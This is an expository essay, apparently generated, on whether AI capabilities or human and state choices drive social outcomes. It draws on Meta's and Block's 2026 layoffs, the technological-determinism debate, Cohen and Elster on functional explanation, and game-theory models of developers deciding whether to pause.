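# Do AI capabilities or the choices of developers and states drive social outcomes?

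## What the question asks

Technological determinism is a family of theories in which technology develops by its own logic and shapes the society that uses it. Critics answer that people decide which technologies to build and how to use them, and could have decided otherwise. The same dispute arises over artificial intelligence (AI). When AI changes a society, does the change come from the technology's capabilities or from what developers and governments choose to build, release, adopt or hold back? Capabilities are what an AI system can do, whether or not anyone deploys it. Social outcomes are changes in employment, economic output, military power, politics or daily life, as distinct from an AI system's test scores.

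### One restructuring, explained twice

In January 2026 Mark Zuckerberg and his senior executives at Meta drew up a plan code-named Project OT, for Organization Transformation. AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, would take over much of the daily work of thousands of employees, and smaller human teams would oversee the agents. *Mark Zuckerberg had a bold plan to replace Meta staff with AI* (Paul, 2026), a Reuters report, says executives explored shrinking many teams by up to 60% through layoffs and moves elsewhere, in two waves, in May and November. On the night of 19 May, hours before the first wave, Zuckerberg called off planning for the second. Meta laid off 10% of its employees the next day.

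One explanation is based on what the agents could do. The executives expected agents to carry most of a team's work, so they planned for smaller teams. By May, internal data suggested that the agents were not delivering the hoped-for productivity gains, which removed the reason for the November wave of cuts. DNA India's *Will Meta lay off 60% of its employees?* reports that Zuckerberg acknowledged at a company meeting in July that agents had not advanced as fast as he expected, though he thought they might improve within three to six months. On this account, the remaining cuts will come when the technology is good enough.

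The other explanation is a string of decisions. Meta both builds and uses AI, so the developer and the buyer were the same company. According to The Free Press Journal's *Meta Explored Upto 60 Per Cent Team Cuts In AI Overhaul* (2026), its executives had visited Asia in 2025 and studied startups organised around AI, and they wanted something similar at Meta. Employees suspected that they were helping to build their own replacements and revolted. Regulators left the choice with the company. The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2026), in *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t*, describe software as a sector with very few regulatory barriers. New York, the first US state to ask about AI in its mass-layoff notices, asks employers only to tick a box.

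Reuters could not determine exactly why Zuckerberg changed course, according to *انهيار خطة زوكربيرغ لتسريح موظفي «ميتا» من أجل الذكاء الاصطناعي*, Asharq Al-Awsat's Arabic version of the story. Meta maintains that it never assumed it would carry out every scenario. The two explanations share the same facts but differ on whether Zuckerberg would have gone ahead despite the revolt if the agents had worked, and whether he would have made the cuts with underperforming agents if the staff had stayed quiet.

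The last of these questions also arises with layoffs at Block, a payments company. In February 2026 its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, announced that he would lay off more than 4,000 people, 40% of the workforce. Lee (2026) reported in *Sorry skeptics, AI really is changing the programming profession* that Dorsey credited new "intelligence tools" and that the share price soared. Narayanan and Kapoor point instead to heavy financial pressure and a headcount that had more than tripled during the pandemic, and they cite a Block data scientist who saw very limited productivity gains. They are arguing for a position, and one employee's view is weak evidence. But they also cite a survey of over 1,000 executives in which 21% had made large cuts in anticipation of AI and only 2% because of AI they had actually put to use. People can apparently lose their jobs because executives believe in an AI capability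 before it exists, which doesn't fit either explanation neatly.

### Three links

Arguments about cases like these tend to run together three separate links between an AI system and a social outcome:

1. Arrival: which capabilities come to exist, and when.
2. Adoption: whether developers release them, and whether firms, public bodies and individuals put them to use.
3. Effect: what a capability in use then does to a society.

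A capable AI system may not be adopted, and an adopted one may have less effect than expected. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) studied 718 firms using a record of 300 million work events, such as code changes and calendar entries. Because the firms adopted AI coding tools at different times, they could compare firms that had adopted the tools with firms that had not yet done so. Coding productivity rose with both AI assistants and AI agents, but the gains did not fully carry through to software output or employment. With agents, the obstacle was code review, in which colleagues check a change before accepting it. Reviewers took longer, commented more and sent more changes back for revision.

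### Four views

According to the capability view, what becomes technically possible and useful largely determines what societies do. Matt Shumer took a strong version of this view in a blog post on AI and work that circulated widely in February 2026. After watching agents do his programming, he concluded that no work done on a computer was safe in the medium term.

The competition view is a version of the capability view in which economic and military rivalry forces adoption. Allan Dafoe, who directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, defended it in a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation. He responded to the old saying that technology merely opens a door by arguing that competition "forces us through".

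The choice view holds that the decisions of developers and states largely determine the outcome, and that they could have decided otherwise. Dotson (2015) writes in this spirit when he examines how people come to believe that a technology is unavoidable, a belief that a determinist would share.

According to the institutional view, laws, organisations, conflicts and shared expectations determine what a given capability does to a society. Narayanan and Kapoor, who hold this view, divide knowledge work into deciding what to do, executing it and delivering the result. They argue that AI compresses the execution, but that better models alone will not remove the work of deciding and delivering.

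Few people take the same view of all three links. Narayanan and Kapoor grant that AI is further along in coding than in other professions and that programmers have adopted it exceptionally fast, but they deny that mass layoffs follow. Dafoe expects competition to override local preferences in the long run, yet he moved to DeepMind partly because he believes that at pivotal moments a great deal depends on the ideas and character of the few people present. Both positions are consistent, because whether a technology spreads over a century is a separate question from who shapes its release in a given year.

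### The debate before AI

Smith (1994), in *Does Technology Drive History?*, credits Karl Marx with launching the modern debate. Marx wrote in 1847 that the hand-mill gives you a society of feudal lords and the steam-mill a society of industrial capitalists. Scholars still dispute whether he meant this as a general law, and most Marxists reject that reading. Early in the twentieth century, the American economist Thorstein Veblen added the claim that working with machines changes how people think. Many accounts trace the term "technological determinism" to him.

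In *Do Machines Make History?*, the economist Heilbroner (1967) split Marx's remark into two questions: whether technology develops in a fixed order, and whether a given technology imposes a given social order. He answered the first with a cautious yes, on the grounds that inventors often reach the same result independently, sudden leaps are rare, and informed people can forecast the general direction of technology decades ahead. He explained this order by arguing that an age can build only what its knowledge and workshops allow. James Watt and Matthew Boulton, for example, had trouble fitting a piston to its cylinder. Heilbroner claimed only that these points made a fixed order plausible enough to investigate.

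His answer to the second question was more divided. A steam-mill needs workers who come to the factory at set hours and managers to supervise them, so the technology shapes how work is organised, but it does not determine who owns the mill. The Soviet Union used much the same machinery as the capitalist countries, and Heilbroner remarked that Marx would have been closer to the truth if he had written "industrial manager" instead of "industrial capitalist". He called his position "soft determinism", a phrase he took from William James.

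Heilbroner also distinguished the invention of a technology from its use. Hero of Alexandria built a steam engine in antiquity, but no steam industry followed. France and then England introduced the manufacture of interchangeable parts, but it failed in both countries for lack of government interest or market demand. It succeeded in the United States, where the government supported it, labour was expensive and no guild tradition hindered it.

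Other writers of the period went further and described technology as a force that escapes human control. Lewis Mumford wrote of "the Machine", in which people serve as cogs. Jacques Ellul wrote of *la technique*, the pursuit of whatever works best. He thought people still choose, but under pressure to choose what is most efficient. Langdon Winner traced the theme through political thought in *Autonomous Technology* (1977).

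In the 1980s a group of sociologists and historians turned against this way of writing. They studied the early years of particular technologies and found competing visions, dead ends, and no agreement on what the finished thing would be. Nobody had decided in advance what the bicycle would look like, for example. Wiebe Bijker, Trevor Pinch and Thomas Hughes gathered such work in a 1987 collection, *The Social Construction of Technological Systems*. According to The New Atlantis' *Remembering Thomas P. Hughes*, they used "socially constructed" to mean that institutions, politics, economics and culture shape an invention, which in turn shapes them.

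After that, scholars mostly applied the word "determinist" to others rather than themselves. Dafoe began his doctorate in a Cornell department that was prominent in the constructivist movement, and he recalls hearing there that determinism was a straw man that no serious scholar defended. That was close to true of its strongest form, which holds that machines are the sole cause of history. Critics also held that describing technology as inevitable is antidemocratic, because it implies that citizens have nothing to decide and gives those who do decide an excuse. Meanwhile, determinist reasoning continued without the label. Walton (2019), in *Technological determinism(s) and the study of war*, finds that military historians have largely avoided the concept but can still fall into tacitly determinist explanations.

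Dafoe thinks the two camps disagree because they were looking at different scales. Scholars who study meetings and workshops find people making decisions, while those who study centuries find trends that no one seems to have decided. He compares the dispute to one between people who explain waves by the wind and someone who has noticed that the water rises with the Moon. The comparison justifies looking for large-scale causes, but it does not show that any particular trend has one.

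Hughes took a middle position, in which people's control over a technology depends partly on how established it is. His 1983 study of electric power covered banks, factories and utility companies along with generators and wires. *Thomas Hughes on electric power as a sociotechnical system* (2020) summarises his view that the technology neither drives itself nor simply follows from its inventors' discoveries. People can steer such a system while it is young. As it grows, it gains what Hughes called technological momentum, because the money already spent, the trained staff and the organisations that depend on it make it increasingly hard to change. For example, it is now hard to build a dense centre for pedestrians in American cities that spread out around the car. According to *Momentum*, an essay on Hughes's concept, Western governments usually began to regulate large technical systems only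 after the systems' initial growth. If Hughes is right, the systems had usually become harder to change by then.

### Inevitable, probable, or insensitive to choice

Much of the old dispute came from the word "determined", which covers at least three claims. An outcome is inevitable if it happens whatever anyone does. It is probable if it will likely happen given how people can be expected to behave. It is insensitive to any one actor's choice if, for each firm or state considered individually, the chance of the outcome is nearly the same whether that actor goes ahead or refuses.

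An outcome can be almost certain whether or not a single developer could prevent it. Suppose ten laboratories could each build a certain system, and each has an independent 50% chance of doing so. The chance that at least one builds it is 1 − 0.5¹⁰, or about 99.9%. If one laboratory renounces the project, the chance falls only to 1 − 0.5⁹, or about 99.8%. Now suppose that only one laboratory could build the system and that it is 99.9% likely to. The outcome is about as probable as before, but this laboratory can prevent it alone. The outcome is not inevitable with ten laboratories either, because a pact that all ten kept would reduce the chance to zero.

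Real laboratories influence one another's decisions. One firm's refusal may persuade others to hold back, or it may leave a gap in the market that they hurry to fill. Which of these happens is an empirical question that cannot be settled by definition.

The question is best understood as asking whether a social outcome would have been much the same if developers or states had chosen differently. We can look for evidence in cases where an inventor was late, a company withdrew or a government refused, and check whether someone else soon did the same thing. A developer or minister also needs to know whether others would go ahead anyway before accepting the losses that come with restraint. Asking whether an outcome is inevitable is harder to test, because almost nobody defends inevitability and anyone who does can answer each counterexample by asking for more time. Asking how probable an outcome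 is works better, but it doesn't separate the rival views. Someone who believes that choices drive outcomes may be as sure as any determinist that a company will release its next model, because he knows the people who run it.

Such a test needs a named actor, a named outcome and a period of time. Dafoe suggests that a breakthrough in AI is likely to come within a limited period. Training neural networks by gradient descent, which adjusts a network step by step to reduce its errors, was conceived long before computing was cheap enough to make it very useful. Once computing is cheap, any doctoral student can experiment, so a long delay becomes unlikely. One researcher's absence might then shift the date a little without changing the decade. The size of the outcome matters as much as the period. The November layoffs at Meta depended on what one man decided one night in May, but the number of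 programmers the whole industry employs ten years later may hardly depend on him.

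## Functional and rational-choice explanations of social change

A functional explanation accounts for a practice by its benefits, as when someone expects firms to adopt AI agents because agents make firms more productive. In a rational-choice explanation, people pick the best option given their aims, their beliefs and what they expect others to do. For example, someone might expect a laboratory to release a model because its managers fear that a rival will release one first.

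Functional explanation seems to belong with the capability view. It is a mistake to pair rational-choice explanation with the choice view just because it is about choices. In some situations every sensible person would choose alike, and a theory of their choices is then really a theory of the situation. The most thorough debate about the two kinds of explanation took place around 1980 among Marxists, who wanted to know whether Marx's claims about technology and social order could still be defended.

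### Cohen's reconstruction of Marx

In *Karl Marx's Theory of History* (1978), the philosopher G. A. Cohen tried to turn Marx's scattered remarks into a theory precise enough to criticise. He restated it in an essay in Roemer's collection *Analytical Marxism* (1986). On Cohen's reading, history is fundamentally the growth of human productive power. That power comes from tools, machines and raw materials, and from the strength, skill and knowledge of the people who work with them. Cohen thought knowledge had the most room to grow, so that in later periods productive power depends largely on useful science. He measured productive power by how little labour it takes to meet the workers' own basic physical needs.

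In this theory, a society's economic structure is the pattern of control over labour and the means of production. A slave controls neither his labour nor his tools, a serf partly controls both, and a wage worker controls his labour but not the machines he uses. Laws and state institutions protect this structure.

Marx seemed to contradict himself by holding both that productive power explains the economic structure and that the economic structure controls how productive power develops. His view of law raises the same difficulty. He wanted economic power to explain the law, but a factory owner can keep others out of his factory because the law gives him that right, so the law appears to explain the owner's economic power.

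Cohen argued that only functional explanation makes these claims consistent. The law gives the owner his power, but it has the content it does because such laws sustain a capitalist economy. Likewise, an economic structure affects how fast productive power grows, and the structure that prevails is the one it is because it speeds up that growth.

Such explanations need careful wording, because an effect cannot bring about its own cause. Shoe factories did not become large because large factories had lowered costs, since they had to be large before they could lower any. In Cohen's wording, they became large because large factories *would* lower costs, which was already true when every factory was small. He called a generalisation of this form a consequence law:

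> If an event of type E would bring about an event of type F, then an event of type E occurs.

In the example, E is the growth of factories and F is the fall in costs. The "if" clause describes what E would do, so it can be true before E happens.

The rest of the theory depends on what Cohen called the development thesis, the claim that productive forces tend to grow in power throughout history. He argued for it on the grounds that people are at least somewhat rational, live in scarcity, and are clever enough to find ways of improving their situation. When they find a method that yields the same product for less work, they tend to adopt it and rarely go back. This functional theory therefore rests on a rational-choice argument. In a passage that the socialist site Left Voice quotes, Cohen remarks that outcomes are inevitable because of what rational people will predictably do.

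To get from the growth of productive power to the shape of society, Cohen reasons as follows:

1. The level of productive power determines which economic structure would advance it further.
2. The structure that would advance it prevails because it would do so.
3. Therefore the level of productive power explains the economic structure.

The conclusion does not follow from the second premise alone. If a society's dominant ideology determined which structure would be most productive, productive structures could still prevail because of their productivity, but the underlying explanation would be ideological. Arguments about AI can have the same gap. Suppose that firms with few employees and many agents outgrow all others. If their advantage comes from how capable the agents are, the technology explains the new kind of firm. But if the tax code creates that advantage by penalising payrolls and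 sparing software, the tax code is the underlying explanation, even though the firms still spread because of their advantage.

Cohen accepted that class struggle may be essential to every major social transformation. He granted that game theory could explain who wins particular struggles, but denied that it could explain which class prevails in the end. In his view, the class best able to develop productive power at the time prevails. A defender of the capability view can similarly grant that executives make decisions, but argue that the technology determines which of those decisions last.

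Cohen also allowed for delay, since a ruling class may keep an outdated structure long after a better one becomes possible. This makes his theory more realistic but harder to test, because an outdated structure that survives for a century does not clearly count against it.

### Elster's objection

The Norwegian social theorist Jon Elster thought Marxists should give up functional explanation and take up game theory. He argued for this in *Marxism, functionalism, and game theory* (1982). In *Explaining Technical Change* (1983) he listed what must be true before one can explain a practice by its function for some group:

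1. The supposed function is an effect of the practice.
2. The effect benefits the group.
3. The people who carry on the practice do not intend the effect.
4. The group does not recognise the effect, or at least does not recognise that the practice causes it.
5. The effect maintains the practice through a causal feedback loop that passes through the group.

The third and fourth conditions exclude benefits that people plan for. If Jack Dorsey cut Block's workforce to raise its share price, his plan explains the cuts without any appeal to a function. Much corporate adoption of AI fails these conditions because executives adopt it for gains they expect. Cohen used "functional explanation" more broadly, applying it to large shoe factories even if their owners built them large on purpose.

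Elster's main complaint was that writers skip the fifth condition. Marx, for example, observed that trade unions were becoming centres of organisation for the working class, which would need them to overthrow capitalism. Elster believed that Marx thought this future usefulness explained the unions, or at least let it distract him from looking for an explanation. That usefulness does not explain why a worker would go on strike when he could stay at work and still get the higher wage the others won. Elster made the same point about claims that inventions serve the needs of capital: "capital is not a collective actor with eyes that see and hands that move".

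He also thought functional explanations were too easy to produce. A practice that harms a group this year may benefit it in ten, and a writer can stop tracing the consequences wherever it suits him. The writer can also change who benefits, choosing the ruling class in one case and society in general in another. Castro and Restrepo find in *How to Make a Functionalist Argument* that many researchers still use "function" as a synonym for any effect or outcome.

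Cohen agreed with much of this. He criticised Marxists who showed that a state policy was good for capitalism and then assumed that this was why the policy existed. Welfare programmes and legal protections for unions might benefit capitalists indirectly, but Marxists need to show both that they do and that this benefit explains why they exist.

Cohen denied that every functional explanation needs a known mechanism. A child can know that a match caught fire because someone struck it without knowing anything about friction or oxygen. Naturalists could know that birds have hollow bones because hollow bones help them fly, before anyone knew how that benefit led to birds having them. Lamarck tried to explain this but failed, and Darwin later succeeded. When the philosopher Peter Singer accused Cohen of misunderstanding Darwin, Cohen replied in The New York Review of Books that he largely agreed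 with Singer. He said that Darwin's distinctive insight was into the mechanism, and that others had already noticed that long necks help giraffes survive.

Elster answered that a consequence law may be true even if the consequence explains nothing. Some third factor might make large factories cheaper and separately make factories grow, in which case the lower costs would not explain the growth. Ordinary causal claims carry the same risk, and researchers usually address it by comparing many cases in which the third factor varies. Elster softened his position in his essay in Roemer's collection, conceding that demanding the full feedback loop was "excessively purist" in principle but maintaining that it was the only workable way to do research in practice. Schwartz (1993) later argued that Elster's emphasis on mechanisms is a better defence of functional explanation than Cohen's laws are.

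Elster's practical point is hard to avoid in the case of AI. A naturalist can examine thousands of species to learn whether hollow bones go with flight, but a historian has only a handful of economic systems to compare, and a student of AI has one technology and a few years of use. Nobody can establish a consequence law from so few cases, so anyone who claims that societies will adopt AI because it is useful has to explain how its usefulness leads to adoption. Cohen admitted that he had no good answer to the corresponding question about Marx's theory.

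### Intention, imitation and selection

In the simplest mechanism, managers intentionally introduce a practice because they see that it is profitable. Cohen's shoe factories may well have grown this way. But a firm does not always have a reason to adopt a practice that would benefit firms as a group, as Elster showed with the problem of labour-saving inventions.

When wages rise, inventors seem to concentrate on saving labour. Marxists explained this by the interests of capitalists, since such inventions reduce the demand for workers and hold wages down. But no single firm invents for the sake of the capitalist class. Economists tried instead to explain it by each firm's own interest, but W. E. G. Salter pointed out in 1960 that a firm facing higher wages gains by cutting any cost. Once the firm has replaced some workers with machines already on the market, a dollar saved on machinery is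 worth as much as a dollar saved on labour.

One reply was that firms expect wages to go on rising and so direct their research towards saving labour. Elster also objected to this, arguing that if all firms saved labour, wages would stop rising and the effort would be wasted. Each firm should make the effort only if the others don't, so assuming that firms are rational does not tell us what they will do. Elster thought that a causal account would have to supply the rest of the explanation. He cited the economic historian Paul David, who suggested that technical progress happens to be faster among machine-intensive methods, and that higher wages push firms towards those methods.

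Imitation requires less foresight than working out the best action. In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950), the economist Armen Alchian argued that managers often cannot know which action would bring the most profit, so they copy firms that seem to be doing well, or try things and keep what works. He added that some practices would become more common even if managers acted at random, because firms that make a profit survive and firms that make losses disappear. An economist could then predict which practices will be common without assuming that anyone understands why they are profitable.

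Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter developed the idea in *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982). In their models, a firm mostly follows routines, which are settled ways of producing, hiring, investing and so on. Firms with profitable routines expand, so more of the industry's activity follows their routines. Firms with unprofitable routines shrink or search for better ones, sometimes by copying other firms.

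Selection of this kind supplies the feedback loop that Elster wanted. The practice lowers costs, which raises profits, and the firm uses its profits to grow, so more of the industry follows the practice. Each link can fail. For example, a firm may drop the practice before the advantage builds up, or pay its profits out to shareholders instead of expanding. Economists often take the loop for granted. *Functional Explanation in Economics* points to theories that explain economic institutions by their efficiency, and finds unstated functional arguments throughout the discipline.

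Pettit (2000), in *Rational choice, functional selection and empty black boxes*, argues that rational-choice and functional explanations can show why a pattern is resilient even when they don't show how it began. Suppose a chief executive introduces AI agents because he admired some start-ups on a trip abroad, with no thought of cost savings. If any successor who removed the agents would soon lose customers and have to bring them back, the savings explain why the practice would survive a change of chief executive. The view that AI capabilities drive social outcomes requires this kind of resilience, because a resilient pattern doesn't depend on the choices of particular people. Showing that a pattern is resilient still takes evidence about what would happen if someone tried to depart from it.

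### How long selection takes

When a practice spreads only because the firms using it outgrow their rivals, the speed of selection depends on how much faster those firms grow. If their output grows at a rate *g* + *s* a year and the output of all other firms grows at *g*, the ratio of the first to the second multiplies by e^(*st*) over *t* years, whatever the general growth rate *g*.

This ratio is 1 to 99 at a 1% share and 99 to 1 at a 99% share, so it has to grow by a factor of 99 × 99 = 9,801. That takes ln(9,801)/*s*, or about 9.2/*s*, years.

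With an advantage of five percentage points a year (*s* = 0.05), the practice takes about 184 years to spread from 1% to 99% of output. With an advantage of fifty points (*s* = 0.5), it takes about 18. In both cases, half of the time passes before the practice reaches a 50% share. Five points is already a large advantage for a firm to sustain, and few technologies remain the best available for 184 years. Selection by growth alone can therefore explain slow change, but it cannot explain why most of an industry would reorganise within a decade unless the advantage is enormous.

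The relevant advantage is a difference in growth between whole firms, and it is also smaller than it may look from inside one. Faster programming does not automatically make a company grow faster, because delays like those Chen and Stratton found in code review can absorb part of the gain.

The practice spreads much faster if firms also copy it. Suppose non-users switch at a yearly rate of *c* times the users' share. The two processes add up, and the time falls to about 9.2/(*s* + *c*) years. With *s* = 0.05 and *c* = 0.5, the practice takes about 17 years to spread instead of 184. When half the industry has adopted it, the remaining firms are switching at a rate of 25% a year.

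Copying can spread a practice even when the practice brings no advantage. If *s* is zero and *c* is 0.5, the practice still goes from 1% to 99% in about 18 years, just as fast as a practice that has a growth advantage of fifty points and that nobody copies. So the rapid spread of AI through an industry is poor evidence that AI is making firms more productive. Executives who copy one another are acting on beliefs, as are those who cut jobs in anticipation of AI.

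Allan Dafoe's argument for the competition view relies on selection among states as well as firms. The calculation suggests that this kind of argument is strongest when applied to change over centuries, or where losing is sudden and total, as in a war of conquest.

### Two games between developers

Rational-choice explanation begins with people who know that they affect one another. Elster describes three ways in which they are interdependent. Each person's outcome depends on what everyone does. Each person's preferences may depend on what others get, if he is generous or envious. Each person's choice depends on what he expects others to do, while they are trying to predict what he will do. To avoid an endless chain of predictions, game theorists look for an equilibrium, a set of choices in which each person's choice is a best reply to everyone else's.

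Suppose two AI developers must each decide, without knowing what the other will do, whether to pause work on a more capable model or proceed. The table gives two sets of payoffs, with higher numbers for outcomes a developer prefers. Game theorists call the first game a Prisoner's Dilemma and the second an Assurance Game.

| Outcome | Prisoner's Dilemma | Assurance Game |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 3 each | 4 each |
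| Only one pauses | 0 for the one that pauses, 4 for its rival | 0 for the one that pauses, 3 for its rival |
| Both proceed | 1 each | 2 each |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a developer whose rival pauses gets 4 by proceeding and 3 by pausing. If the rival proceeds, the developer gets 1 by proceeding and 0 by pausing. Proceeding is therefore a dominant strategy, the best option whatever the rival does. Both developers proceed and get 1 each, although each would have preferred the 3 they would have got if both had paused. As Elster notes, neither needs to predict what the other will do. An observer who has the payoffs right can predict the outcome without knowing anything about the two chief executives, and it would be the same if one were replaced by a more cautious person facing the same payoffs.

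The Assurance Game differs in that each developer prefers a joint pause to getting ahead alone. If the rival pauses, pausing yields 4 and proceeding yields 3. If the rival proceeds, pausing yields 0 and proceeding yields 2. The best choice therefore depends on what the rival will do. Let *q* be the probability that the rival pauses. Pausing then yields 4*q* on average, and proceeding yields 3*q* + 2(1 − *q*), or 2 + *q*. Pausing is better only if 4*q* is greater than 2 + *q*, which requires *q* to be above two-thirds. A developer that thinks its rival is 60% likely to pause should proceed, even though both prefer a joint pause.

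The Assurance Game has one equilibrium in which both developers pause and another in which both proceed. The payoffs alone do not determine which occurs. It also depends on what each developer expects the other to do, and a reputation for caution, past dealings between them, or an agreement can shape those expectations. A bare promise may not be enough. The game theorist Robert Aumann pointed out in 1990 that in such games, even a player who intends to proceed gains if the other pauses, receiving 3 instead of 2 here. Each developer therefore has a reason to promise a pause whatever it intends to do, and its rival would be wise to ask for a way to verify it.

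Developers may face something like the Prisoner's Dilemma or something like the Assurance Game, depending on what they stand to gain and lose. If being first brings a lasting monopoly and the system is safe, a developer does best by getting ahead alone, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma. If the system is dangerous enough to harm the developer that builds it, even the winner may do better with a joint pause, as in the Assurance Game. Formal models of AI races vary these stakes, but the record of actual pauses is better evidence of what the stakes are than numbers chosen for illustration.

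The claim that character makes no difference in the Prisoner's Dilemma needs a qualification, because the payoffs may already reflect character. Elster distinguishes material rewards from rewards that also reflect concern for how others fare. Suppose the numbers in the table are material rewards, and that a developer values each unit its rival receives at a fraction *a* of a unit for itself. If the rival pauses, pausing is worth 3 + 3*a* and proceeding is worth 4. If the rival proceeds, pausing is worth 4*a* and proceeding is worth 1 + *a*. If *a* exceeds one-third, pausing is better in both cases, so this developer would pause under the same material rewards that make a selfish developer proceed. The situation alone therefore determines the result only if something, such as the threat of bankruptcy, makes every developer care about roughly the same things.

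Governments can change the payoffs too. If a state imposed a penalty worth more than 1 on any developer that proceeded, pausing would become the dominant strategy. An economist would then explain the pause by the developers' incentives and a historian by the state's decision to impose the penalty, and both would be correct. The state may face a similar game with other states, which would raise the question of whether it was really free to impose the penalty.

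Elster observes that cooperation can be rational if the players expect to meet again, don't know when the last meeting will be, and care about the long run. Suppose two developers face the Prisoner's Dilemma every year, and each will pause until the other proceeds, and then proceed forever. A developer that proceeds gains 1 this year, since it gets 4 instead of 3, and loses 2 in every later year, since it gets 1 instead of 3. If it values each year at a fraction *d* of the year before, those losses total 2*d*/(1 − *d*), which is more than the gain if *d* is greater than one-third. A joint pause can then last, but so can a race in which both always proceed. The argument fails if a developer can proceed in secret, or if one year's lead would decide the contest permanently, since the rival could then no longer retaliate.

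### Situations with a single exit

Whether a rational-choice explanation supports the capability view or the choice view depends on how much room for choice the situation leaves. The philosopher Spiro Latsis drew this distinction in *Situational determinism in economics* (1972), using the term "single-exit" for situations in which objective conditions such as costs, demand and technology leave only one sensible course of action. His main example was a small firm in a perfectly competitive market. The firm cannot set its own price and goes out of business if its costs are higher than its competitors', so an economist can predict its behaviour without knowing how its owner thinks.

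In a market with only a few large sellers, by contrast, each seller has to guess how the others will respond and often has several defensible strategies. Latsis objected that economists analysed these markets, too, as if sellers had only one reasonable option. Only a few companies develop the most capable AI systems, so on his distinction we would expect their leaders' character and beliefs to matter more than a wheat farmer's.

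Later economists kept Latsis's distinction but disagreed about how to use it. Nightingale (1994), in *Situational determinism revisited*, finds that it effectively shows how strongly economists want fully deterministic models, but agrees with critics who faulted Latsis's grounds for defending his alternative. Neves (2004), in *Situational analysis beyond 'single-exit' modelling*, argues that single-exit models do not take full account of how the world works, and that one can analyse people's situations without assuming they always act rationally.

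Debra Satz and John Ferejohn reached a related conclusion in *Rational Choice and Social Theory* (1994). Protevi (2016) summarises their argument in *Lecture notes on Debra Satz and John Ferejohn*. Most philosophers had taken rational-choice theory to be a theory of psychology, but it does poorly as one because people often settle for what is good enough or choose inconsistently. Satz and Ferejohn proposed that its successful explanations are about people's surroundings. The theory works best where scarcity and competition severely limit what people can do, because one can then infer their interests from their position.

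Satz and Ferejohn used firms and political parties as examples. A firm in a competitive market behaves as if it were maximising profit, whether its owner is greedy or loves the product, because firms that behave otherwise do not last. Parties are likewise more predictable than individual voters. Satz and Ferejohn also cited James Scott's work on peasants who live close to starvation and avoid risk because one bad harvest could kill them.

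Their account makes rational-choice explanation similar to explanation by selection. If competition removes the firms that do not maximise profit, it hardly matters whether the survivors calculated or were lucky. But this limits what one can infer about AI developers, because some face less competitive pressure than others. A start-up that will run out of money in six months has to release something that sells. A company with large profits from another business can survive delaying a model for a year, so its behaviour depends more on who runs it. Zuckerberg seems to have had this kind of freedom when he called off planning for Meta's November layoffs.

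In *Rational choice agency and structure* (2013), a writer at the political science blog Duck of Minerva finds it ironic that critics accuse game theorists of neglecting social structure. The writer argues that game theorists mostly study how behaviour changes when structural conditions change, and if anything leave too little room for agency. The writer knows at least one who says game theory has made him doubt free will.

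The historian Robert Brenner's essay in Roemer's collection shows that strategic analysis can also support the institutional view. Brenner takes up Adam Smith's account of growth, in which self-interested producers specialise, sell in the market, and cut their costs to stay competitive. He argues that Smith assumed what he needed to explain. Through most of history peasants had their own access to land and tools. They had good reason to grow the full range of food they ate and sell only the surplus, because a family that specialised depended on the market for its food. Producers and rulers who could take goods by force often had more reason to improve their means of doing so than to improve production.

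In Brenner's account, everyone acts rationally, yet for centuries their choices kept productivity from growing steadily. Under capitalist property relations, where producers have to buy what they live on, equally rational people specialise and innovate. Cohen expected productive power to bring about the property relations that suit it, whereas Brenner argues that the property relations had to change first. New technologies and trading opportunities did not lead people to change these relations deliberately, because lords and peasants usually tried to preserve the arrangements they lived by. The change was an unintended result of conflicts between them, whose outcome depended on the balance of power in each place. If Brenner is right, one can predict what a rational peasant would do under either set of property relations, but only the history of those conflicts explains why he lived under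 one and not the other.

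## The case that capabilities and competition decide

Defenders of the capability view look at longer periods and wider areas than Brenner does. They argue that societies that face the same problems and rivals end up using much the same technology, whoever wins the local conflicts, and they expect AI to follow this pattern.

### The Mechanize argument

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The future of AI is already written*, compare humanity to a stream running into a valley. People can put barriers in its way, but the water still reaches the valley floor. Their argument has five steps:

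1. Each technology depends on earlier ones, so technologies appear in roughly the same order whatever people want.
2. Societies that face similar problems arrive at similar solutions, because there is often only one efficient solution.
3. A society can delay or regulate a technology, but it cannot forgo one that brings quick, overwhelming economic or military advantages.
4. AI that replaces workers entirely will bring such advantages, because AI that only assists workers can do no more than the available workers allow.
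5. Someone will therefore build AI that replaces workers, whatever any one company decides.

They infer that a company can only speed up this outcome or wait for others to bring it about. All three run Mechanize, a company that works on automating jobs, and they end by inviting software engineers to help "accelerate the inevitable". They gain if recruits and investors believe them, which is a reason to check their examples but doesn't make the argument wrong.

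Some technologies must come before others, but this does not mean that the next one follows quickly. Barnett and colleagues point out that nobody could invent the telescope before learning to grind lenses. Yet Italian craftsmen were making spectacles by about 1300, and the earliest known telescopes date from 1608. Better evidence of speed comes from inventors who independently reached the same result at nearly the same time, and from Barnett and colleagues' estimate that GPT-4 was trained about two years after enough computing power became available.

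For the second step, Barnett and colleagues compare Spain with the Aztec empire, which Hernán Cortés reached in 1519. The two had developed separately for more than 10,000 years, yet both had irrigated fields, planned cities, currency, hereditary nobles, tax officials and professional armies. But the Aztecs had no iron tools and no carts. Barnett and colleagues could answer that a cart is little use without horses or oxen to pull it, so the Aztecs faced a different problem. That is a fair answer, but a determinist could explain away almost any difference between two societies this way. The similarities are also so general that someone who knew only that a society had a king, nobles and an army would know little about what it was like to live there.

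Barnett and colleagues address two of the obvious counterexamples to the third step. They say the United States could do without most nuclear power because it had coal, gas and hydroelectricity, and that human cloning would take decades or centuries to give anyone a competitive advantage. Nuclear weapons and encryption had no such substitutes and gave an immediate advantage, and attempts to contain them largely failed. These explanations are plausible, but they were made after the fact. To test the claim, someone would have to identify in advance which technologies have close substitutes and slow rewards, and then see whether societies give up only those.

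Barnett and colleagues also leave more to choice than their title suggests. If Mechanize can hasten full automation, its timing depends partly on what companies do, and other companies or governments can presumably delay it. They favour haste because they expect material abundance and medical cures, but they offer little support for this separate claim.

### Competition pushes societies through the door

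Barnett and colleagues mostly assume that rivalry will harm a country that abstains. Dafoe tried to explain how in his 2015 paper *On Technological Determinism*, with a theory he called military-economic adaptationism. It holds that economic and military competition limits how societies and their technologies can develop, often so much that the outcome is predictable.

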